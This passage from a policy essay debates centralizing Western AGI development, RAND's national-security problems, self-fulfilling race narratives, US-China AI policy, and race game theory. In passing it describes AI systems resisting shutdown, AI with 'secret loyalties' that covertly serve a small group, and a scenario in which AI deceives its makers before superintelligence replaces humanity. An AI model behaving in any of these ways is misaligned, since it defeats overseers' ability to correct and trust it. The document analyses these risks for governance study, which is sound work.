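Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had examined that trade-off in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They use "centralizing" to mean merging all the developers, or closing all but the leading one, so that a single project does pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. Several companies still count as several projects even if they need a licence for each big training run. "Western" mostly means American, and they treat Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the United States.

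| What merging might affect | Expected effect | Their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less of it | Probable, but the effect may be small |
| Racing with China | Could go either way | Low; their guess is that it would intensify |
| Theft of model weights | Harder to carry out, but more tempting | Low for China, higher for weaker thieves |
| Concentration of power | Greater | Probable, but the size depends on the project's design |

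Merging Western developers into one project would reduce competition among them less than it seems, because regulators could restrain several separate companies, and teams inside a merged project might still compete. Separate companies also have some reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, which a monopoly would lack.

The effect on competition with China depends on the length of the American lead. A longer lead leaves time for safety work, as in Amodei's argument for "breathing room", so speeding up American development might reduce the pressure to race. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the companies' chips would gain about a year. But if China merged its own developers in response and gained six months, and bureaucracy delayed the American project by another six, the lead would be no longer than before. China might also try to slow the project, for example by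 blockading Taiwan.

The project might not use even a longer lead to slow down. If Congress had funded it to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to justify pausing, especially when they were close to winning. I. J. Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, would continue while Congress held budget hearings.

Merging the projects could also help or harm security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, and the government could lend its best protection. But thieves can get in through people and buildings, and a merged project might have more of both than the separate companies together. It would also be a more attractive target, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would do more to keep the weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest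 motive to steal them. This makes the security case for merging stronger for people who mainly fear terrorists with biological weapons than for Aschenbrenner and the Harrises, whose concern is Chinese intelligence.

### Who could stop the project

Aschenbrenner thinks a constitutional government is the safest holder of superintelligence because it has a tested chain of command. Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralization because they are concerned that a single project would bring the government and the AI developers so close together that neither could restrain the other. They don't claim that chief executives are more trustworthy than presidents.

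If several companies are developing AI, the leader's rivals have the expertise to notice its wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. The companies also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives many people access to them. A single project could keep its best AI to itself and could more easily hide what Hadshar and Davidson call secret loyalties, meaning that the AI secretly favours a small group, for example by giving biased advice or letting that group covertly control it. They acknowledge that fierce competition could also make it easier for a chief executive to excuse skipping the checks that would reveal such a loyalty.

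The law could place some of the same restraints on a single project. It might require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it to lobby politicians and invest in the media. But with no rivals to take its customers if it withheld its products, the project would lose nothing by ignoring such rules unless someone enforced them. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no design that seemed strong enough to restrain the project once it had enormous power.

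One of Aschenbrenner's safeguards is officers who refuse illegal orders. An automated army would hardly need officers, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a replacement. Developers could decide beforehand what an AI should do when a president's order seems to conflict with the Constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. AI systems might also refuse to help anyone seize extreme power, even by legal means. This could protect against a president or a chief executive, but only if developers don't secretly train the AI to make exceptions.

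Keeping several companies would not be enough on its own. *AGI and World Government*, a later Forethought note, says that a large enough intelligence explosion could make the first project to build AGI a de facto world government. If so, the leading company could become the single project without any merger. Hadshar and Davidson would try to prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one.

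The second rule would become stricter as progress accelerated. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year when Forethought wrote, so the rivals would be roughly a year behind. At Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude a year, they would be about ten weeks behind. That suits a rule meant to prevent domination, but every sale would create another copy of the weights that someone could steal, and regulators would have to enforce the rule against the most powerful company in the world.

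### What would change their minds

Hadshar and Davidson hold their view tentatively and think that anyone very confident in centralization is making a mistake. They would reconsider if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation could not restrain competing companies, if China turned out to have too little computing power to speed up in response, or if someone designed convincing safeguards for a single project.

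Their estimate of the danger from AI itself also matters a lot. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent. The researchers who spoke to the Harrises mostly gave higher figures for losing control. Someone who believes the highest of those figures and thinks a single project would be safer might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange.

A reader made a related objection in the discussion below Forethought's essay. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous ones, where more projects mean more draws. If each project had a 10 percent chance of building a catastrophic system, and the chances were independent, five projects would have a 41 percent chance of building at least one. That figure is probably too high, because developers that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together,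 but more projects would still increase the risk. The reader also doubted that a safe AGI built three months earlier would help much, because attacking people is easier than defending them.

The authors replied that one good project might make the others safer. It could find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, or show that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. They would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader gave a shared solution a 75 percent chance of making a meaningful difference, and convincing evidence of danger only 30 percent. But the reader doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

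The Hugging Face attack of 2026 partly tests how companies respond to frightening evidence. It helped bring about the White House Accord, but the Accord is voluntary, and evidence that comes after an attack is a poor substitute for a warning from a careful laboratory.

In the same discussion, the authors conceded that their argument might hold only for current systems and those of the next few years. Once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world, a single bad project might outweigh any number of good ones. This concession matters more if AI advances quickly. If AI takes ten years to get from human level to that point, governments can start with several projects and merge them later, but if it takes six months, they have to choose between one project and several before the dangerous period begins.

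Unlike Aschenbrenner, Hadshar and Davidson consider a single project plausible but not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns three times what it costs to build, there is room for more than one. Competition law discourages monopolies, and a government can be deeply involved through contracts and partnerships. They think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between them, so they favour work that helps in both cases, such as better security and ways to detect secret loyalties.

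### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, begins with a question for the US Senate: what would the government do if a company announced that its next model could replace a million of the world's best programmers at the touch of a button? Jim Mitre directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks. His testimony draws on a February 2025 paper that he wrote with Joel Predd, and it sets out five problems:

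| Problem | What AGI might do |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give the first country to have it a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that prevents any cyber retaliation |
| Systemic shifts | Change the balance of power as armies adopt it, for example by favouring those who search over those who hide |
| Empowered nonexperts | Guide amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | Act on its own in the world, perhaps resisting attempts to turn it off |
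| Instability | Lead countries to arm or attack because of what they think a rival is about to achieve |

Aschenbrenner's military argument is mostly about wonder weapons. On systemic shifts, Mitre says that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. If AGI follows that pattern, a government might gain more by helping its armed forces use AI than by owning the lab that develops it.

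Some of the remedies conflict. NSI's summary of a later talk by Mitre, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), reports his warning that progress on one problem could worsen another. For instance, a crash programme to build a wonder weapon first would alarm rivals and add to instability. Spreading powerful AI widely, as Hadshar and Davidson want, could give nonexperts more help with dangerous tasks, unless the companies selling it had good safeguards.

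Nothing on the list deals directly with who would control AGI inside the United States, which is Forethought's main concern. A later paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and if competing powers stay stable enough for them to build a society in which that is possible.

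### Planning without a date

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises work backwards from a forecast date for superintelligence to decide when the government must act. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, treat AGI as a credible possibility whose date nobody knows. They think that assuming AGI won't come would leave the country with no ideas for what to do if it did.

A simple test shows how the two approaches differ. Ignoring its other benefits, a precaution is worth taking if

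p × B > C

where p is the chance that AGI arrives soon enough for the precaution to matter, B is the harm it would then prevent, and C is its cost. If p is 10 percent, a measure that costs $1 billion has to prevent more than $10 billion of harm, which is a low bar for something that might stop the theft of an AGI. A merged national project must pass the same test with a much larger C, because its costs include the power it concentrates and the attacks it might provoke. It needs either a high p or great confidence in its benefits.

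Repairing known security flaws is worthwhile even if p is zero, and officials call such measures "no-regrets" actions. Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting where two members of Congress and specialists from RAND and elsewhere discussed which no-regrets actions the government could take against misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

Mitre asks the government to do three things now. Its national security staff should understand what AI can do, since private companies are developing it. They should experiment with military uses, with enough computing power and with the people who would operate the systems. The government should also have plans ready for emergencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. None of this requires a merger, although China could see the search Mitre suggests for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" as the beginning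 of one.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on exercises RAND has run in which participants work out what an AI-related national crisis would mean, in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. Such exercises can reveal problems while there is still time to fix them, for instance that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, but they can't show how likely a crisis is.

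The Harrises' construction times show a limit to this approach. A government can write a plan for securing AGI in a month, but it needs at least about a year to build a large data centre. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) asks leaders to be ready to adapt their plans to events that might come this decade, and warns that some steps that seem infeasible now will seem obvious in hindsight. For anything slow to build, being ready means paying for part of it early, such as a site, a design or a supply of transformers. A government that does this is still acting on a forecast, but it loses less if the forecast is wrong.

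### Less time to decide and less time to correct

If the next training run has to start or stop within days, a single authority has an obvious advantage over five companies that must first agree. Hadshar and Davidson accept that fast progress raises the stakes, and Mitre takes the possibility of fast progress seriously. They do not share Aschenbrenner's conclusion because fast progress also leaves less time to discover that the authority made the wrong decision.

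Suppose a project relies on a faulty safety test and needs eight weeks to find the fault. At today's pace, it would do eight weeks of work that depends on the test in that time. At ten times the pace, it would do 80 weeks' worth, more than a year and a half, and that work may include the AI systems that the project would use to look for the fault.

Separate projects can help with mistakes that outsiders can see and reverse. A competitor might notice a secret loyalty, or succeed with a safety method that the leader rejected. Separate projects help much less with a reckless training run that ends in a loss of control, because the least careful of five developers can cause a disaster for everyone. A single authority that can forbid such a run is better protection against that danger.

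Hadshar and Davidson suggest an arrangement that might provide both. Several companies would build and sell AI, but they would need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable system. That body could stop all of them without controlling a superintelligence of its own. It would have to interpret ambiguous tests within weeks, which Aschenbrenner doubts a regulator can do, but the head of the government project he favors would have to do the same.

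## Whether such writing creates the race it describes

Hadshar and Davidson fear that a single American project would push China to speed up its own AI programme. Some critics think a widely read forecast could have the same effect before anyone builds anything. If officials come to believe that a decisive race is near, they may act as though it had begun, and their rivals may respond by doing the same, which would help make the forecast true.

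The worry is older than *Situational Awareness*. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about a race as well as those of the race itself. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Killer Apps* (2019), a *Foreign Affairs* article, that the idea of an AI arms race creates dangers of its own, because countries that feel they are racing may rush out unsafe systems.

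Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, developed the charge in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls this story a fiction that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

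### How a forecast could fulfil itself

The charge describes a loop:

1. Writers tell American officials that AGI is near, that the first country to have it will dominate the rest, and that China is trying to get there.
2. The officials restrict China's access to chips, spend more on AI and loosen the rules for American companies.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that Washington considers AGI decisive, and start a crash programme.
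4. American officials take the programme as proof that the writers were right.

Such writing creates the race only if at least one government would have behaved differently without it. If both would have raced anyway, the writers only predicted the race. But an accurate forecast can still do harm. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge whose contributors think the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

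A war game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* shows how such writing might start the race it describes. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers took part, and both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players worked within a scenario written for them, so the game shows only that the belief is enough to produce such moves, not that governments hold it.

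The speed premise makes the loop more likely because it removes the time to check what a rival is doing. Suppose American intelligence agencies would need a year to find out whether China has a secret AGI project. At today's pace, a government that waits for the answer risks falling a year further behind. At ten times the pace, it risks falling ten years behind. By a simple calculation, it should race without waiting if

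p > C ÷ L

where p is the chance that China has such a project, C is the cost of racing, and L is the loss from waiting if the project exists. If L is twice C, officials need to think the project at least as likely as not. If faster progress makes L ten times larger, a 5 percent suspicion is enough.

An official who reasons this way can still underestimate C by treating China's plans as fixed, which is the mistake Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge is about. Racing does more harm if it provokes China into a race that China would otherwise have avoided.

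Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable, because the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the greater danger. A shorter period would give governments fewer occasions for misjudgement, but less time to correct each mistake.

### Who listened in Washington

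*Situational Awareness* quickly found readers. In June 2024, the Axios article *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* summarised it in ten points and called it a useful synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations". Ivanka Trump later shared it on social media. Neither fact shows that an official changed policy because of the essay, and the Axios description implies that many of its ideas were already circulating.

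There is better evidence that a senior official read another text, *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence published in April 2025. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. But he had already warned against heavy AI regulation at a Paris summit that February, so the scenario can't have been the source of his reluctance.

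The US–China Commission is the most obvious example of a body that Aschenbrenner may have influenced. It asked for a "Manhattan Project" five months after he had predicted one, but the main evidence of his influence is that timing and the resemblance between its proposal and his prediction. Others had already made the comparison. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 *Politico* article by Samuel Hammond that called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

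The Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, documents an older and broader influence. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, three ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give its first owner lasting dominance. In January 2025 Axios reported that President Biden's senior officials had privately said every move they made on AI was calculated to keep China from reaching AGI first.

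So beliefs very like Aschenbrenner's did affect American policy, but they reached officials largely through commissions, think tanks and appointments, and in part before he wrote. The dates help to separate influence from coincidence:

| Event | Date | Connection with the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's commission asks for tighter controls | 2021 | Earlier than all of them, but Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* |
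| The Biden administration restricts chip exports to China | October 2022 | 20 months before *Situational Awareness* |
| The US–China Commission asks for a "Manhattan Project" | November 2024 | Five months after *Situational Awareness*; influence plausible but unproven |
| Vance discusses *AI 2027* | May 2025 | He says he read it, but he already opposed heavy regulation |
| President Trump says Nvidia may sell H200 chips to China | December 2025 | The opposite of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei advised |

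Officials who rejected the speed premise also kept using race language. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. His colleague David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, a commercial goal that people can hold without believing that the winner takes everything. In Congress, both parties used race language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America has to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China".

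The administration's export decisions suggest that the texts had limited influence. In May 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips, and the H200 sales came with a 25 percent charge payable to the US government. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, finds that his predictions about computing and energy held up much better than his expectation that Washington would treat AI as a security emergency. Rendall and colleagues read the chip sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

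### What China's government appears to want

Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that this had not happened. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and showed no sign of investing heavily in a Manhattan-style project. They wanted to spread AI through the economy so that China could depend less on cheap exports.

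Later evidence in the Transformer article supports the same conclusion. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, which is cautious wording for a government in a race. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American model would need to do.

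Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although they have much less money. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about the method. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. A developer who holds that view has less reason to spend everything on giant data centres.

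This is fairly good evidence about China's public policy and weaker evidence about its secrets. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not *obviously* racing, "at any rate in public". A secret project might not appear in public records, just as no American budget document mentioned an atomic bomb in 1943. The evidence also comes from a small circle: Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the paper behind the Transformer one, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. But the Transformer article quotes China specialists from Carnegie, Brookings and Stanford, who broadly agree with him.

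A Chinese AGI project would be harder to hide than a plan to start one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that American analysts follow the electricity use of Chinese data centres, chip smuggling, and the careers of the most important researchers. It adds that Western observers have sometimes overestimated Chinese progress in AI. They have also underestimated it, as DeepSeek's success showed.

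Such writing can create a race only if China responds to American alarm, and the responses documented so far fall well short of a crash programme. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Such people did exist, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements by Chinese scholars and policy bodies about intelligence explosions, deceptive AI and machines that copy themselves. In 2026 China's commerce ministry answered Amodei's essay with an accusation of hegemony.

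American talk of a race therefore seems to have weakened the case for caution in Beijing without starting a race for AGI there. China could still start a crash programme. If it did so in 2027, Aschenbrenner could claim to have predicted it, while Ó hÉigeartaigh could blame people like Aschenbrenner for causing it. To judge between them, it would help to know whether Chinese leaders were reacting to American policies and statements or to their own scientists' results.

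### The German bomb and the missile gap

Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that whether AI looks like a race depends on two beliefs. One is that AI will be a more important weapon than nuclear arms. The other is about whether the rivalry is more like the Second World War, a struggle for survival, or the Cold War, a longer contest. In both conflicts, a country armed itself against a lead it only imagined its rival had.

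The physicists who urged Roosevelt to act in 1939 feared a German atomic bomb. They had good reason, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the year before and Germany soon began wartime research on it. But in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale bomb programme. In late 1944 American investigators found proof of how little Germany had achieved, but the Manhattan Project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany was no longer a threat, while nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Three months after Germany surrendered, the United States used the bomb against Japan.

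The case shows that a reasonable mistake about a rival can start a project that then continues for other reasons. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that important participants came to regret their work, and concludes that an AGI project should spend heavily on finding out how far its rivals have got. American fear helped start a race with the Soviet Union, but it did not make Germany race, so the case doesn't show a forecast fulfilling itself. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Spies supplied much of the Soviets' other information about the American project.

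The missile gap, which Lovely compared to the Commission's alarm about China, is closer to what the critics have in mind. Fear of a Soviet lead in missiles grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. American intelligence corrected its estimate of Soviet missiles only in September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

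So a false alarm can still have effects after it is corrected, and the rival may eventually do what the alarmists said it was doing. But the United States and the Soviet Union were already competing in missiles, and the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Soviet leaders a separate reason to build more, so nobody can say how much of the later build-up the false alarm caused. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. Chinese leaders have made no such boasts about AGI, so the evidence for a Chinese race is weaker than the evidence for the missile gap was.

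It took almost four years to expose the missile gap as a mistake. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, AI could go from automated research to superintelligence in less time, so a similar mistake about China might come to light only after both countries had finished racing.

### What the writers can say in reply

Aschenbrenner calls his prediction of a government project descriptive, although he also recommends the project. Even a purely descriptive prediction can help create a race, just as a newspaper that predicts a bank run can cause one without advising anybody to withdraw money. His view of free speech is a better defence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* explains that he calls himself a "speech deontologist", someone who says what he thinks even when the consequences are a reason not to. Few people would want researchers to hide what they believe about such an important technology.

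That principle justifies Aschenbrenner in giving his honest opinion on when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't justify overconfidence about China. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critique from June 2024, objects that his essay presents the United States and China as destined enemies and would make doubters look like traitors. Aschenbrenner also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI would decide "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives". A Chinese official who believed that would have a strong reason to start racing.

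Another reply is that the race began long before the essays. This is plainly true of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing fiercely before 2024, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is among mainly American companies. It is only partly true of governments. They were competing over chips, military uses and exports, but *Against racing to AGI* denies that the United States and China were racing to AGI even in 2025. A writer who turns that competition into a race to AGI has still changed what the governments are competing for.

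Officials would also have learned about AGI without reading Aschenbrenner. An article from the AI Now Institute cites a March 2025 interview, headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", with Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI and helped prepare the 2022 export controls. People like him had their own contacts in the laboratories. This reply greatly reduces the responsibility of any single author. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole literature, because officials learned that AI was improving fast and that China was racing at the same time. The laboratories could show them that AI was improving, but had no special knowledge to support a judgement about Beijing.

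The early-warning defence is stronger. If AGI is near, a government that learns of it late will improvise, and a frightened government with no plan may be the most dangerous kind. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* advises Washington to avoid strategic surprise by staying in close touch with AI companies, testing their newest models, and watching for breakthroughs abroad. These steps can reduce the risk of a needless race, because better information about China makes a false alarm less likely.

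But the defence covers only the warning. A writer can tell the government that AGI may arrive by 2027 and ask it to study China's intentions, as RAND's researchers more or less do, without calling for a trillion-dollar effort to win. That call needs a further argument. Even after DeepSeek, not every analyst called for more speed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several saw it as a reason to slow China with export controls. Beijing also sees these controls as hostile, but they don't require American companies to hurry.

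### *AI 2027* as a warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote *AI 2027* with several colleagues. In their story, a leading American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and signs appear that the company's newest AI is deceiving its makers. Officials and executives must then decide whether to continue. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay from Perry World House, quotes the scenario's description of the dilemma, in which the developers think they must go on "or they will catastrophically lose to China". In the "Race" ending, they continue, and superintelligent machines replace humanity. In the "Slowdown" ending, they switch to a safer design, and the future turns out well.

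The story is meant to make readers afraid of racing, and *Against racing to AGI* accordingly says that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing it. The group's later work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, supports this reading. Rendall and colleagues list it among works calling for international limits or a moratorium on advanced AI.

A reader can still take away the wrong lesson, because even in the happier ending the United States concentrates its computing power in one company and stays ahead of China while that company makes its AI safe. The authors said they were not recommending this as a plan, but an official might reasonably conclude from it, as Aschenbrenner does, that the way to survive is to have a big enough lead. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests how this can happen. He had read a warning against racing, and his first thought about a pause was that China might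 not join it.

A scenario is probably better at persuading people that a race is coming than at persuading them to avoid one. A race needs only that each side act on its fears, and the reader can watch that happen step by step. Avoiding it requires an agreement that somebody still has to design. *AI 2027* described the danger more than a year before its authors published a detailed proposal for avoiding it.

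### The charge of financial interest

Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund of the same name. Transformer reports that it manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the things his essay says America must build in enormous quantities. He has said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". Axios warned its readers in June 2024 that he was not a disinterested party.

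This is a reason to check his claims, and many of them are easy to check. Readers can judge his estimate of the number of automated researchers, for example, regardless of who makes money from it. His motive matters more where he relies on unnamed colleagues and rumours from inside the laboratories, because readers then have only his word. However, he says he gave up close to $1 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and a person who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would probably invest in it too.

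The fund is also weak evidence of his views on China. It gains when companies spend more on AI, which they would do even in a purely American race. It might even lose money if the government took over the industry, as he thinks it should.

Other people have profited more directly from the rivalry. Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and in 2022 his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later he published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against an American bid for superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if by "war" he meant ordinary military and economic competition, but readers of the advertisement could not have known that.

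Companies also use the story of a race with China for purposes unrelated to superintelligence. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic invokes China in support of chip export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI arms race justifies aggressive investment and helps private companies shape the policies that govern them.

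Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison gives officials a good reason to get their information about China from people who don't sell chips, models or military software. It doesn't show that the threat is imaginary, since companies can also profit from accurate warnings.

Critics of the race story also have connections. Transformer's article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. It also lists Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AGI and China. Readers can check the article's account against the Chinese plans it cites, just as they can check Aschenbrenner's arithmetic.

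## Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Whoever started the race, a government still has to decide whether joining it would make the country safer. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that it would not. They grant two assumptions that advocates of racing already hold: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally, above all to survive. If both are true, they argue, a race risks a great-power war, the loss of human control over the system, and the end of liberal democracy in the country that wins.

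Katzke and Futerman don't claim that the assumptions are true. The political scientist James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues report, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, the advantage would not be decisive, the first premise of *The Manhattan Trap* would be false, and the case for a desperate race would fail. A government could still want a general lead in technology. Katzke and Futerman call that the dominant view in American politics and don't object to it, so they are arguing against Aschenbrenner's position rather than every plan for staying ahead of China.

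### The three dangers

Nuclear peace depends on each side being able to strike back. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would have a reason to launch one. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to take away China's ability to strike back. Chinese leaders who believed him would have to act before the Americans finished the system. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, so Katzke and Futerman expect something smaller, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories. China might gamble that the United States would not start a nuclear war over such an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to use the expectation of such attacks as a deterrent.

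Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without much risk of war, and find a flaw in each:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing, and the United States doesn't need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But electricity use, construction and the movements of researchers would probably give the project away.
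- China might think it could win. But then the race must be close, with no time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the project helps China keep up, and if they can't, China can stop it only by force. Moderately good security might still preserve a lead without making China desperate, but officials could hardly know in advance how much security that would take.

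A race could also make war more likely, even if superintelligence weren't decisive. Rendall and colleagues expect competing armies to hand more decisions to AI, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. Governments can count a rival's missiles but not its AI abilities, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI could give a country a decisive advantage. It would be worse because a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of the country that built it. It would be more likely because a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast; otherwise, rivals would keep up or intervene. That speed leaves little time to invent new methods of control, and the old ones may stop working as systems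 become thousands of times more capable. A close race also tempts each side to move people and chips from safety research to making AI more capable.

This is a stronger version of Tegmark's objection to Amodei, because it stops advocates of racing from assuming fast progress when they discuss weapons and slow progress when they discuss safety. Aschenbrenner could answer that automated researchers would speed up safety work too, and in Situational Awareness he suggests giving that work a large fraction of the computing power. This might help a lot, but the automated researchers would be the same kind of system that people were trying to make safe.

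The danger to democracy, which also worries Forethought, is that whoever commands such a system could use it against opponents at home. A race would add haste and secrecy, so the public would have no say in whose orders the system follows. This gives Americans a good reason not to race, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that states want above all to survive, since a state can survive the loss of its democracy. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, although they might fear that whoever ran the project would overthrow them.

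### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Even if a race is this dangerous, two rational governments might be unable to avoid it. People often describe arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The payoffs in this table are illustrative. Higher is better, and country A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B refrains | B races |
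|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by refraining. A therefore races either way, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had refrained. Promises to refrain don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence change the order of the payoffs. Since even the winner of a race might face war or lose control of its system, mutual restraint becomes each side's best outcome:

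**Trust dilemma**

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but if B refrains, A now does better by refraining too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

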